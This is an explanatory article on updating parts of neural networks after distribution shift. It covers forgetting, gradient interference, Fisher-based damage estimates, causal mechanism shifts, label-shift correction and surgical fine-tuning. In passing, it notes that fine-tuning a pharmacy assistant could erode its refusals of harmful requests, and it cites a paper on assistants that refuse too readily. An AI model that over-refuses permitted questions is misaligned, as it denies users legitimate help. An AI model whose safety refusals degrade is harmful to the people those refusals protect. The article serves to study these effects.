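# Updating part of a neural network after distribution shift without damaging the rest

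## Why changing part of a network can change the rest

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. An image classifier may have tens of millions of weights, and a language model many billions. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's output as its input. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, write this as a composition of functions, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, where each fᵢ has its own weights.

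Training sets the weights, starting from more or less random values. It uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight slightly against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Fine-tuning continues the process on a network that already works, usually with fewer examples and smaller steps.

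Neural networks perform best on data similar to the data they were trained on. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, with the source distribution before it and the target distribution after it. The shift is often narrow, which makes it appealing to retrain only the part of the network it concerns. Such a partial update changes some of the weights, or adds new ones and leaves the old ones fixed. But nothing marks which behaviours a weight affects, and most weights are shared weights, which contribute to several behaviours at once. Changing them to improve one behaviour therefore changes others too. This unwanted change is called collateral damage. When it reduces performance on earlier tasks or data, it is usually called forgetting.

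### Two cases

Suppose a hospital uses an image classifier to find tumours and has just bought a new scanner. The disease and the labels are the same as before, but the images look different. Lee and colleagues use a real dataset with this kind of shift, Camelyon17, which contains medical images from several hospitals, and they attribute the shift largely to lighting. The hospital's engineers have a small batch of labelled images from the new scanner. They want the classifier to read these images without getting worse at images from the old scanner, or at rare tumours missing from the batch. Medical imaging researchers know this risk well. *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) concerns a model that learns one dataset, then a second, and may forget what it learned from the first.

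A hospital has another reason to care, because the tests and approvals of its old classifier apply to one exact set of weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, note that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs. Although their method can restore the released file bit for bit, they concede that an updated model is a different function and that the old validation does not transfer to it.

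In the second case, a company adapts a general language assistant to pharmacy. Earlier training taught the assistant to refuse harmful requests, be honest about what it knows, and stay within its instructions. Its safety depends on these behaviors, and the company doesn't intend to change them, but they rely on the same weights as everything else the assistant does. Pharmacists often ask about lethal doses and dangerous drug combinations, and these questions resemble ones the assistant should refuse. Training it to answer them could weaken its other refusals, since even training on harmless data can have that effect.

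### A short history of forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described "catastrophic interference" in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff followed in 1990 with a paper on network models of recognition memory. The problem has hardly changed since. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025), a model that continues training in the standard way typically becomes good at the new task and is no longer good at the old one. Replay, a remedy that mixes old examples into the training, dates from the 1990s. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes moving each weight away from its old value, with a larger penalty for weights that mattered more to the old task.

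Larger models still have this problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model of 1.3 billion parameters a thousand trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The LoRA drop occurred even though none of the original weights had changed. The addition still feeds into the same layers for every input, old or new, so freezing the original weights did not isolate the old behaviour.

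A drop in test score can mean that a network has lost knowledge or only that it temporarily can't recall it, and a single score can't distinguish the two. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies alone. When the new answers overlapped only with those in B, recall of A collapsed early, partly recovered as training continued, and later declined slowly. Set A never reappeared in the training data, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. They propose that learning the new facts shifts all the old internal representations in the same direction, which blocks recall of A but leaves its facts intact. The network's normalization layers then reverse the shift once it has learned the new facts. They attribute the later decline to small changes specific to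 each fact, which permanently destroy knowledge. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, the network forgot steadily, without the early collapse and recovery.

### How one training step reaches an old input

The basic mechanism fits in one line of algebra. Take a network with a single numerical output and a squared-error loss. For any input, the gradient of the output lists how much the output would change per unit of change in each weight. One step on a new example changes the weights by the learning rate, times the error (target minus current output), times this gradient. To first order, the output on an old input then changes by

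change in old output ≈ learning rate × error on the new example × (gradient at new input · gradient at old input)

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. When two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, the product is large and their outputs change together. If the product is zero, the step does not change the old output.

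A model with two weights can illustrate the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. The weights start at (1,1), so the input (1,1) gives 2, but after the shift it should give 3. The error is 1, and a gradient step with learning rate 0.5 adds 0.5 to both weights. A partial update could instead freeze the first weight and add 1 to the second. Both updates make the output for this input exactly 3.

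| Input | Output before | Both weights updated: (1.5, 1.5) | Second weight only: (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the new example | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (1,−1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The old input (1,0) has an inner product of 1 with (1,1), so the formula gives a change of 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. This matches the full update, which moves the output from 1 to 1.5. The partial update doesn't change the output for (1,0), but it moves the output for (0,1) twice as far as the full update did. It also changes the output for (1,−1), which the full update left unchanged.

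Freezing a weight can increase interference, as the last row shows. The freeze removes one term from the inner product, and that term may have been cancelling another. For (1,−1), the two contributions were +1 and −1, which cancelled until the freeze removed one of them. A part is safe to change only if nothing else uses it, or if everything else that uses it needs the same change.

For a small enough step, the same formula holds approximately for deep networks, with gradients in place of inputs. The leftover terms shrink with the square of the learning rate. The inner product of the gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the version for classifiers, where the error is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the right label, and a further factor rescales the effect by what the network currently predicts for the old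 input. In his demonstration, a network that classifies handwritten digits takes one training step on a "4". It then gives more probability to the label 4 when shown a "9", but its prediction for a "0" hardly changes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on assistants that refuse too readily, applies the same decomposition to the first token (word or word fragment) of a reply, to trace how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. Similarly, training the pharmacy assistant to answer dosage questions could make it more likely to answer a poisoning question, if the two have similar gradients.

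*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in language models by training each model on questions it had got wrong and measuring how many of the questions it had got right were forgotten. If the loss gradient for a previously correct question has a negative inner product with the gradient for the training questions, a step that lowers the training loss raises the loss on that question. Among the questions with negative inner products, the paper compared the third of them with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. On medical exam questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters forgot 46.0% of the first group and 1.2% of the second. Most of the other comparisons gave similar results, but in one, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters forgot 12.6% and 11.1% on the same medical questions.

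The formula is fairly good at ranking which examples an update will harm most, but much worse at predicting the effect of a whole training run, because the gradients change as the weights move. For this reason, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel and then argues that a version fixed at its starting value cannot be what matters in deep learning. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how small weight changes during a LoRA run altered a model's margin on each protected fact, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. Predictions for new small changes correlated with the outcome at 0.974 to 0.998, in models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but five preregistered predictions of actual forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took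 a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which they had checked the approximation.

### Measuring the damage

The interference formula covers one old input at a time. To add up the change over all the old data, we need a distance between the old model and the new one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over possible outputs, it is the average of log p − log q when outputs are drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

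Fisher information links this distance to the weights. Take an old input, draw an output from the model's own predictions, and compute the gradient of that output's log-probability with respect to the weights. Multiply the gradient by itself to form a square table, with one entry for every pair of weights, and average the tables over old inputs and over draws. The result is the Fisher matrix F. A large entry on its diagonal belongs to a weight whose slightest movement alters the predictions. For a small update Δ, the divergence on the old data is then approximately

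KL ≈ ½ × Δᵀ F Δ

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) includes a derivation for continual learning, and *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) has a more recent one. There is no term proportional to Δ alone because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when Δ is zero. The estimate also doesn't distinguish improvement on old inputs from harm, since both increase it.

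In the two-weight example, suppose the model's prediction is a bell curve of variance 1 around its output. If the old data consist only of (1,0), F has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the estimate is 0.125 for the full update and 0 for the partial one. If the old data are half (1,0) and half (0,1), the estimate is still 0.125 for the full update but rises to 0.25 for the partial one. Whether the choice of which weight to freeze was a good one therefore depends on the old data.

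In practice, F is too large to store. A billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries, so most methods keep only the diagonal and lose the information on how changes to different weights cancel. If the old data consist only of (1,−1), the full update does no damage, but the diagonal estimate of the damage is 0.25. In large models the error can be enormous. Liu and colleagues tried to predict how much new knowledge a model could absorb from a budget based on the diagonal Fisher, and found it wrong by a factor of up to 383. Software adds further errors. Van de Ven points out that popular code libraries use the correct labels in place of the model's own predictions and square the gradients of whole batches instead of single examples. In his tests on a small image benchmark, elastic weight consolidation reached 84.9% accuracy with exact values and 83.4% with the batch shortcut.

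It is also unclear how well KL divergence tracks what people care about. Using a small network and a simple digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that divergence on the new training data was the best predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of this on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, more divergence went with more forgetting. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation between divergence and lost instruction-following was often negative. Six runs for each pairing of model and task are too few to settle the question, and divergence on new data is not the quantity that the Fisher estimate approximates. Still, a pharmacy project that monitored only this divergence might wrongly conclude that its model had forgotten little.

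### Three questions that are easy to run together

There is a reasonable argument that distribution shifts often affect only part of the process that generates the data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) treats a shift as an intervention on that process. If the process consists of independent mechanisms, an intervention should disturb only a few of them, and a network whose modules matched the mechanisms would need to adapt only a few modules. However, even a change that seems confined to one mechanism, such as a new hospital scanner, may coincide with others, because hospitals don't buy scanners at random. If the new scanner is in the cancer ward, the mix of patients has changed as well as the images.

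The causal argument is about the world, and nothing in ordinary training forces a network's weights to be divided the same way. For each model, Yang and colleagues count the weights that contribute negatively to the inner product of the two gradients, and typically get 50% to 75%. The low end of that range is weak evidence of conflict, since two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half the weights by chance. The counts do show that the conflict has no obvious location in the network. Storage can be more separate in a network designed for it. When Lin and colleagues trained only a few slots of a large built-in memory, the score on NaturalQuestions dropped by 11%.

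Even when only one part of a network needs to change, training can change other parts too. In the two-weight model, suppose only the effect of x₂ has doubled, so the right weights are (1,2). Only the second weight needs to change, but the ordinary gradient step goes to (1.5,1.5), because a single example isn't enough to tell which effect has doubled and the step spreads the correction over every weight that could help. The updated model is wrong by 0.5 on both (1,0) and (0,1). Freezing the first weight gives exactly the right weights, and the resulting change in the output for (0,1) from 1 to 2 is a correction, not damage. If the effect of x₁ had doubled instead, the same freeze would still produce (1,2), but the right weights would be (2,1). The errors on the two old inputs would then be 1 each, twice those of the full update.

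In language models, the damage can also occur away from the weights that learn the new material. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) froze different groups of weights in turn and traced most of the forgetting to the output embeddings, specifically the rows for tokens that the new text rarely contains, while the new learning happened elsewhere. Each row holds the weights that score one token as a candidate for the next. The standard loss can be expected to cause something like this because it raises the score of the token that actually comes next and lowers the scores of all the others, so a token absent from the pharmacy texts only has its score lowered. Repairing those rows after training recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost.

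## Working out what has changed in the data

A tumour classifier can get worse because the images look different, because tumours have become more common, or because doctors have changed their definition of a tumour. These problems need different repairs, and if tumours have only become more common, the model may not need retraining. An engineer planning a partial update therefore has to find out what has changed before choosing which weights to change.

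### Why the change might be local

The data a network meets has a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the variables involved. With X for the image and Y for the label, there are two ways to split it into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

The conditional distribution P(X | Y) gives the probability of each image given the label. The products P(Y)P(X | Y) and P(X)P(Y | X) are always equal, but only the first follows the order of events, since a tumour affects how a scan looks and not the other way round. With more variables, the causal factorization multiplies together each variable's distribution given its direct causes. These distributions are called the causal mechanisms.

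Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model that stores the distribution of altitudes, and of temperature given altitude, can keep the second part when it is applied to the other country. If it instead stores the distribution of temperatures, and of altitude given temperature, both parts have to change.

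The example rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues add the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the causal factors. Independence alone doesn't guarantee this, because independent mechanisms could still all change at once.

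To see what happens in the non-causal factorization, suppose a scan either shows a suspicious mark or doesn't. The mark appears in 90% of patients with tumours and 10% of patients without, and the tumour rate rises from 10% to 40%.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(tumour) | 10% | 40% |
| P(mark, given tumour) | 90% | 90% |
| P(mark, given no tumour) | 10% | 10% |
| P(mark) | 18% | 42% |
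| P(tumour, given mark) | 50% | 86% |
| P(tumour, given no mark) | 1.2% | 6.9% |

Only one number has changed in the causal factorization (the first three rows), while every number has changed in the non-causal factorization (the last three). In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) prove that for any two variables where one causes the other, a change to either causal mechanism changes both non-causal factors, unless the effects cancel exactly. This is awkward for a classifier because it has to learn the quantities in the last two rows.

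### Actions that change several things

Perry and colleagues rely on the assumption that shifts are sparse, but stress that it is a hypothesis and hard to verify. Their formal version of the assumption is also fairly weak, since it requires only that some mechanisms change and some don't.

A more basic objection is that a single action need not correspond to a single mechanism. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) consider the hours someone spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The hours must add up to 24, so nobody can exercise more without doing less of something else, and a change in health could come from either. How someone makes a change also matters. A lower speed limit and better public transport can both reduce traffic on a road, but the speed limit may send drivers onto other roads.

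They start from a set of elementary actions and define the causal structure so that each action changes at most one mechanism. Elementary actions are then local by definition, but a real shift may combine several of them, as with the new scanner in the cancer ward.

In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) consider imperfect interventions on several variables at once to be the norm in practice. Their statistical model allows several mechanisms to differ between countries, but it favours explanations with few differences and rules out differences too small to matter. Applied to World Values Survey answers from 2017 to 2022, the model found underlying factors that they interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, in line with a widely accepted map of cultural differences. The result is weak evidence that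 real shifts are sparse, because they built the preference for few differences into the model. They also assume that the same underlying views produce the same distribution of answers in every country. For the hospital, the equivalent assumption would be that all scanners show a tumour in the same way, but the new scanner shows it differently.

### Inputs, class frequencies and the relation between them

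Statisticians distinguish several kinds of shift by which part of the distribution changes. The pharmacy assistant can illustrate each kind if we treat it as a classifier that decides whether to answer a question.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example | Data that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, P(X) | P(Y given X) | More questions about children's doses | Unlabelled inputs |
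| Label shift | Class frequencies, P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A larger share of questions it should refuse | A random labelled sample, or unlabelled inputs if P(X given Y) is known to be stable |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Possibly P(X) | A new rule on which questions to answer | Labelled examples from after the change |

One way to detect a change in the inputs is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it beats chance on inputs it hasn't seen, the two distributions differ. This test needs no task labels, but it doesn't identify the kind of shift, because a change in class frequencies also changes the inputs. In the tumour example, the share of scans with a mark rose from 18% to 42%. The test can also miss concept shift completely, because a new rule may reverse the right response to a question without changing the questions themselves.

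A small labelled sample is often enough to detect a large change in class frequencies. Among 50 randomly chosen scans, a tumour rate of 10% would give about 5 tumours, typically between 3 and 7, while a rate of 40% would give about 20. Detecting a change in P(Y | X) usually takes more labels, because the engineers have to compare labels among similar images. Some rare kinds of tumour may not appear in the 50 scans.

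Knowing the causal direction helps to predict which kind of shift to expect. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe an experiment in which a child places a ball on a sloping track and two light barriers measure its speed further down. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not the effect of position on speed. Moving the barriers changes the effect of position on measured speed but not the distribution of starting positions. The distribution of speeds could change without changing P(position | speed) only if both changes happened at once and were carefully matched. For a model that predicts speed from position, covariate shift is therefore plausible but label shift is not.

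In tumour detection the label is the cause, so label shift is the more natural of the two. The new scanner doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, because it changes P(X | Y), which in general changes both P(X) and P(Y | X).

### Finding the mechanism that changed

If the causal order is known, one can test each mechanism separately. If it isn't, the shifts themselves can help to find it. Perry and colleagues' Mechanism Shift Score compares candidate causal graphs, each of which is a diagram of which variables directly cause which. For every variable and every pair of environments, such as two hospitals, it tests whether the variable's distribution given its supposed causes differs between the two. The score of a graph G is the number of differences:

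MSS(G) = Σ over variables j, Σ over pairs of environments e, e′ of 1[Pᵉ(Xⱼ | causes of Xⱼ in G) ≠ Pᵉ′(Xⱼ | causes of Xⱼ in G)]

The bracket equals 1 if the distributions differ and 0 if they don't. If two hospitals differ only in their tumour rate, the graph in which tumours cause marks scores 1 and the reversed graph scores 2. The true graph always has the lowest score, but another may tie with it. Both graphs score 2 if both mechanisms differ, and 0 if neither does. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, likewise show that for two variables, variation in either the cause or the cause-to-effect relation is enough to identify the causal direction.

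With enough environments, the true graph is very likely to be the only one with the lowest score, as long as each mechanism differs between some pairs of environments and not others. If two candidate graphs remain and each mechanism has a 50% chance of differing between any two environments, Perry and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of finding the true graph is 89% with 20 environments. The bound falls to 22% if the chance of a difference is either 10% or 90%.

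The score compares hospitals in pairs because two of them may differ in only one mechanism even when every mechanism varies somewhere in the full set. In simulations with six variables and error-free tests, the score recovered the full graph given enough environments. A method that pooled all the data did not narrow the set of candidate graphs it started with. Perry and colleagues also tried the score on measurements of 11 proteins under 9 experimental conditions. Most of the resulting causal directions matched the accepted network, and the rest are disputed in the literature.

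When updating a network, the individual terms are more useful than the total because each term equal to 1 identifies a mechanism that differs between the old and new hospitals. But the method needs a list of meaningful variables and assumes that no hidden common causes vary within an environment. A hospital could apply it to age, diagnosis and scanner settings, but it would be hard to apply to individual pixels.

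### Dividing up a drop in performance

A mechanism can change without hurting the classifier, so engineers may also want to know how much of the increase in error each change causes. They can find this out by combining mechanisms from the source and target distributions and measuring the classifier's error on each combination.

Suppose the classifier predicts a tumour whenever the mark appears in a scan. The tumour rate has risen to 40%, and the new scanner shows the mark in 70% of tumours, down from 90%. It still shows the mark in 10% of healthy patients.

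| Tumour rate | Tumours that show the mark | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 40% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 70% | 12% |
| 40% | 70% | 18% |

The error has risen by 8 percentage points. If we change the tumour rate first, it adds nothing and the scanner then adds 8. If we change the scanner first, it adds 2 and the tumour rate then adds 6. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each change's contribution over both orders, which gives 3 points to the tumour rate and 5 to the scanner.

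The engineers can simulate the new tumour rate on the old scanner, rather than collect scans for that row, by giving each old tumour scan a weight of 4 (0.40/0.10) and each old healthy scan a weight of two-thirds (0.60/0.90). This doesn't work if the target contains kinds of images that the source lacks, because there is nothing to reweight. Simulating the new scanner also requires enough labelled scans to estimate how it shows tumours.

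The answer also depends on the performance measure. The higher tumour rate alone left the error rate at 10%, but it raised the probability of a tumour in a scan with a mark from 50% to 86%. The probabilities reported by a classifier would have become badly wrong even though its error rate had not changed.

### When only the class frequencies change

In one case a modular update is exact. Bayes' rule says that P(Y | X) is proportional to P(X | Y) × P(Y). If the class frequencies change and P(X | Y) doesn't, the new probabilities follow directly from the old ones:

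new P(y | x) = old P(y | x) × [new P(y) / old P(y)] ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all classes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the tumour rate goes from 10% to 40% and the classifier gives a scan a 0.30 probability of showing a tumour. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.40/0.10 gives 1.20. For the healthy class, multiplying 0.70 by 0.60/0.90 gives about 0.47. Dividing 1.20 by the sum of these two results gives an adjusted tumour probability of 0.72.

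The engineers haven't retrained any weights. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. In such a network, the correction adds the logarithm of each frequency ratio to the corresponding score, and removing it restores the old model. If the old probabilities were right for the source distribution, the new ones are right for the target. The correction changes the output for almost every scan, but the shift requires each change. Any scan that used to have a tumour probability above 1 in 7 is now more likely than not to show a tumour.

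The new frequencies can be estimated without labels. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 90% of tumours and 10% of healthy scans. If the new tumour rate is π, the classifier should flag a share 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of the new scans. If it flags 42% of them, the estimate of π is (0.42 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.40. With more classes, the same method gives a system of linear equations. The coefficients come from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class for examples of each true class.

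Weak classifiers give noisy estimates. Here, an error of 1 percentage point in the share of flagged scans changes the estimate of π by 1.25 points. If the classifier flagged 60% of tumours and 40% of healthy scans, the same error would change it by 5 points.

Expectation-maximization is an alternative that uses the predicted probabilities directly, so it is sensitive to a classifier that is over- or underconfident. It starts from the old frequencies, corrects each prediction, and averages the corrected predictions to get a new estimate of the frequencies. It then corrects the original predictions using the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

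Both methods fail if P(X | Y) has changed. Suppose the tumour rate is still 10%, but the new scanner produces marks in 30% of healthy patients instead of 10%. The classifier now flags 36% of scans, and the first method estimates a tumour rate of 32.5%. Correcting for this false rise would make the false alarms worse. Moving to the cancer ward could also change P(X | Y), even with the old scanner, because tumours there may be larger or more advanced and so look different. The correction also can't account for a disease that was absent from the source data, since its old frequency was zero. A small batch of labelled new scans can help show whether P(X | Y) has changed. If the classifier flags a very different share of tumours or healthy scans than before, more than the class frequencies has changed.

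### Do causal models adapt faster?

The frequency correction is quick because the part that changed is small and easy to isolate. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a causal factorization gives a similar advantage to models that learn by gradient steps.

Researchers compared two models of a pair of variables, A and B, where A causes B and each has ten possible values. The causal model stored P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stored P(B) and P(A | B). Both can represent any joint distribution, and both fitted the original data equally well. The researchers then changed P(A) and let the models learn from new examples. The causal model had to relearn only the 9 free parameters of P(A), because its P(B | A) was still correct and the gradient for it averaged zero over the new data. The other model had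 to relearn 99 free parameters. In 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the other model eventually caught up.

Bengio and colleagues then used adaptation speed to discover the causal direction. Their meta-transfer objective is

R = −log[p × L(A→B) + (1 − p) × L(B→A)]

Here p is the current belief that A causes B, and each L is the probability that one model gave to the new examples as it adapted to them. Lowering R moves p towards the model that predicted them better. Starting from 0.5, p converged to 1 within 500 episodes of adaptation, whether each variable had 10 possible values or 100.

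The number of parameters that have to change doesn't fully explain the result, because standard guarantees for gradient descent typically don't depend on it, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. The main difference between the two models is the squared distance from the old parameters to the nearest ones that fit the new data. In support of the original experiment, they prove that when the cause changes, this distance is at least K times larger for the anticausal model, where K is the number of values each variable can take.

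The result is different when the effect changes. Le Priol and colleagues studied the case where B gets a new distribution that no longer depends on A. Only one causal mechanism has changed, P(B | A), but the causal model has to rewrite that whole table. The difference between the two squared distances is

causal − anticausal = (K − 1) × (‖s* − c‖² − R²)

Here s* is the new distribution of B, written as scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The point c and the radius R (unrelated to the objective above) depend on the old distribution. The causal model starts closer only if s* lies within distance R of c.

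In simulations with K = 20, the old mechanisms were first drawn uniformly at random. The causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's lead was larger, so it did better on an equal mix of the two. With sparser mechanisms, it kept only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after changes to the effect. Results were similar for normally distributed variables. The causal model can therefore adapt more slowly even when only one mechanism changes, so adaptation speed is an unreliable test of causal direction unless one knows which kind of change has occurred.

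### From causal models to ordinary classifiers

The models in these experiments had separate parameters for each mechanism, and their variables were the true cause and effect. Neural networks can have a similar structure. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, 2022) compares monolithic models with modular ones that have one module per variable, where each module receives only that variable's direct causes.

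An ordinary image classifier learns only P(Y | X), and its inputs are pixels. Bengio and colleagues warn that sparse changes can't generally be expected in raw data like this, even if the changes are sparse in the underlying variables. They illustrated this by rotating A and B into two mixed variables. With a rotation of 45 degrees, neither causal direction had an advantage. They learned the rotation that undid the mixing, but this only required finding one angle. An image network would have to learn how millions of pixel values relate to unlabelled causes.

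A further problem in tumour detection is that P(Y | X) runs from effect to cause, so a change in either the tumour rate or the scanner can alter it. Bayes' rule gives a correction for the tumour rate, but no comparable formula exists for a new scanner. Even if the engineers know that only the scanner has changed, they still have to find out which weights to retrain. Whether the shift affects inputs, intermediate features or outputs is only a rough guide.

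## Choosing which layers to retrain

Engineers who retrain only part of a network usually choose the last layer or the last few. In an image classifier, the early layers detect edges and textures, which most tasks need, and the last layer turns features into labels. Retraining the last layer makes sense when the labels have changed, but that layer may be the one that least needs retraining when the images have changed, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Lee and colleagues found that the best layers to retrain depend on the kind of shift, and that retraining only those layers can work better than retraining the whole network.

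### Surgical fine-tuning

Their method, surgical fine-tuning, starts from a network trained on the source data. The engineer picks a set S of layers and solves

minimize L(θ₁, …, θₙ) over θᵢ for every i in S

θᵢ is the weights of layer i, and L is the loss on the labelled target examples. Layers outside S keep their old weights. Full fine-tuning means S = {1, …, n}, and the usual partial update means S = {n}. Lee and colleagues also tried retraining early and middle layers. They divided each network into a few blocks of consecutive layers and retrained one block at a time.

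"Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts" compares three kinds of shift. In an input-level shift, the images look different but show the same things. CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C, for example, contain ordinary photographs with added noise, blur or frost. In a feature-level shift, represented by Living-17 and Entity-30, the classes stay the same but their members change. A classifier that learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, for instance, must now classify polar bears. In an output-level shift, the relation between features and labels changes. CIFAR-Flip creates this shift artificially by numbering the ten classes in reverse order. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the source labels correlate with an irrelevant feature, such as water in the background of a bird photograph, and this correlation is absent from the target data.

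These seven tests used convolutional networks, ResNet-26 for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for the others. Target accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | No retraining | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Input | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Feature | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
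| CIFAR-Flip | Output | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Output | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Output | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Retraining the first block worked best for input-level shifts, a middle block for feature-level shifts, and the last layer for output-level shifts. The gain over full fine-tuning was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-Flip but smaller than the standard error on Living-17.

The most relevant test for the hospital is the one on Camelyon17 that used a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues retrained the transformer on 100 labelled images from a new hospital and used another 100 to choose settings such as the learning rate. Accuracy at the new hospital was 86.2% before retraining. It rose to 90.1% after retraining only the last layer, 92.3% after retraining all layers, and 95.6% after retraining only the embedding layer, which turns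 patches of the image into vectors.

These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. Lee and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and the network reached 96.2% accuracy at the new hospital before training on any images from it. Retraining all layers then raised accuracy to 96.4%, and retraining only the embedding layer raised it to 96.9%. Using a better optimizer in the original training therefore helped more than surgical fine-tuning did. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, retraining the last three blocks with plain stochastic gradient descent gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning. With AdamW and a larger transformer, full fine-tuning matched or slightly beat retraining the last three blocks.

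### Why the best layer depends on the shift

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by the independence of causal mechanisms, and give a more exact version for a network with two layers:

f(x) = vᵀ φ(Bx)

The matrix B is the first layer, the vector v is the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the new scanner changes every image x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the first layer's original output exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. For instance, if the scanner doubles the brightness, the new first layer halves it. Retraining only the last layer may not be enough. If A reverses the sign of every input and all the entries of Bx used to be positive, φ now outputs only zeros, and changing v cannot recover the lost information.

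If instead the images stay the same and every label is multiplied by a number t, replacing v with tv is an exact solution. Retraining the first layer can fail. If t = −1 and every entry of v is positive, no choice of B makes the output negative.

Full fine-tuning could reach either of these solutions too, so they don't explain why it does worse. To explain that, Lee and colleagues study a linear network, without φ, whose target data include a few input directions that the source data lacked. They prove that a target sample can be large enough to cover the new directions but too small to cover the old ones. With such a sample, training only the first layer eliminates error on the target distribution with high probability, while full fine-tuning leaves some error at every point in training.

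Suppose a network outputs v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), where b holds the first layer's weights, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. In the source data x₃ was always zero, and training ended at v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0), so the network wrongly outputs 0 for (0,0,1). The target batch contains (1,0,0) and (0,0,1), each with the right answer 1, so x₂ is zero in both examples. Training only the first layer on this batch raises b₃ to 1 and leaves the other weights unchanged, which makes the network right for every input.

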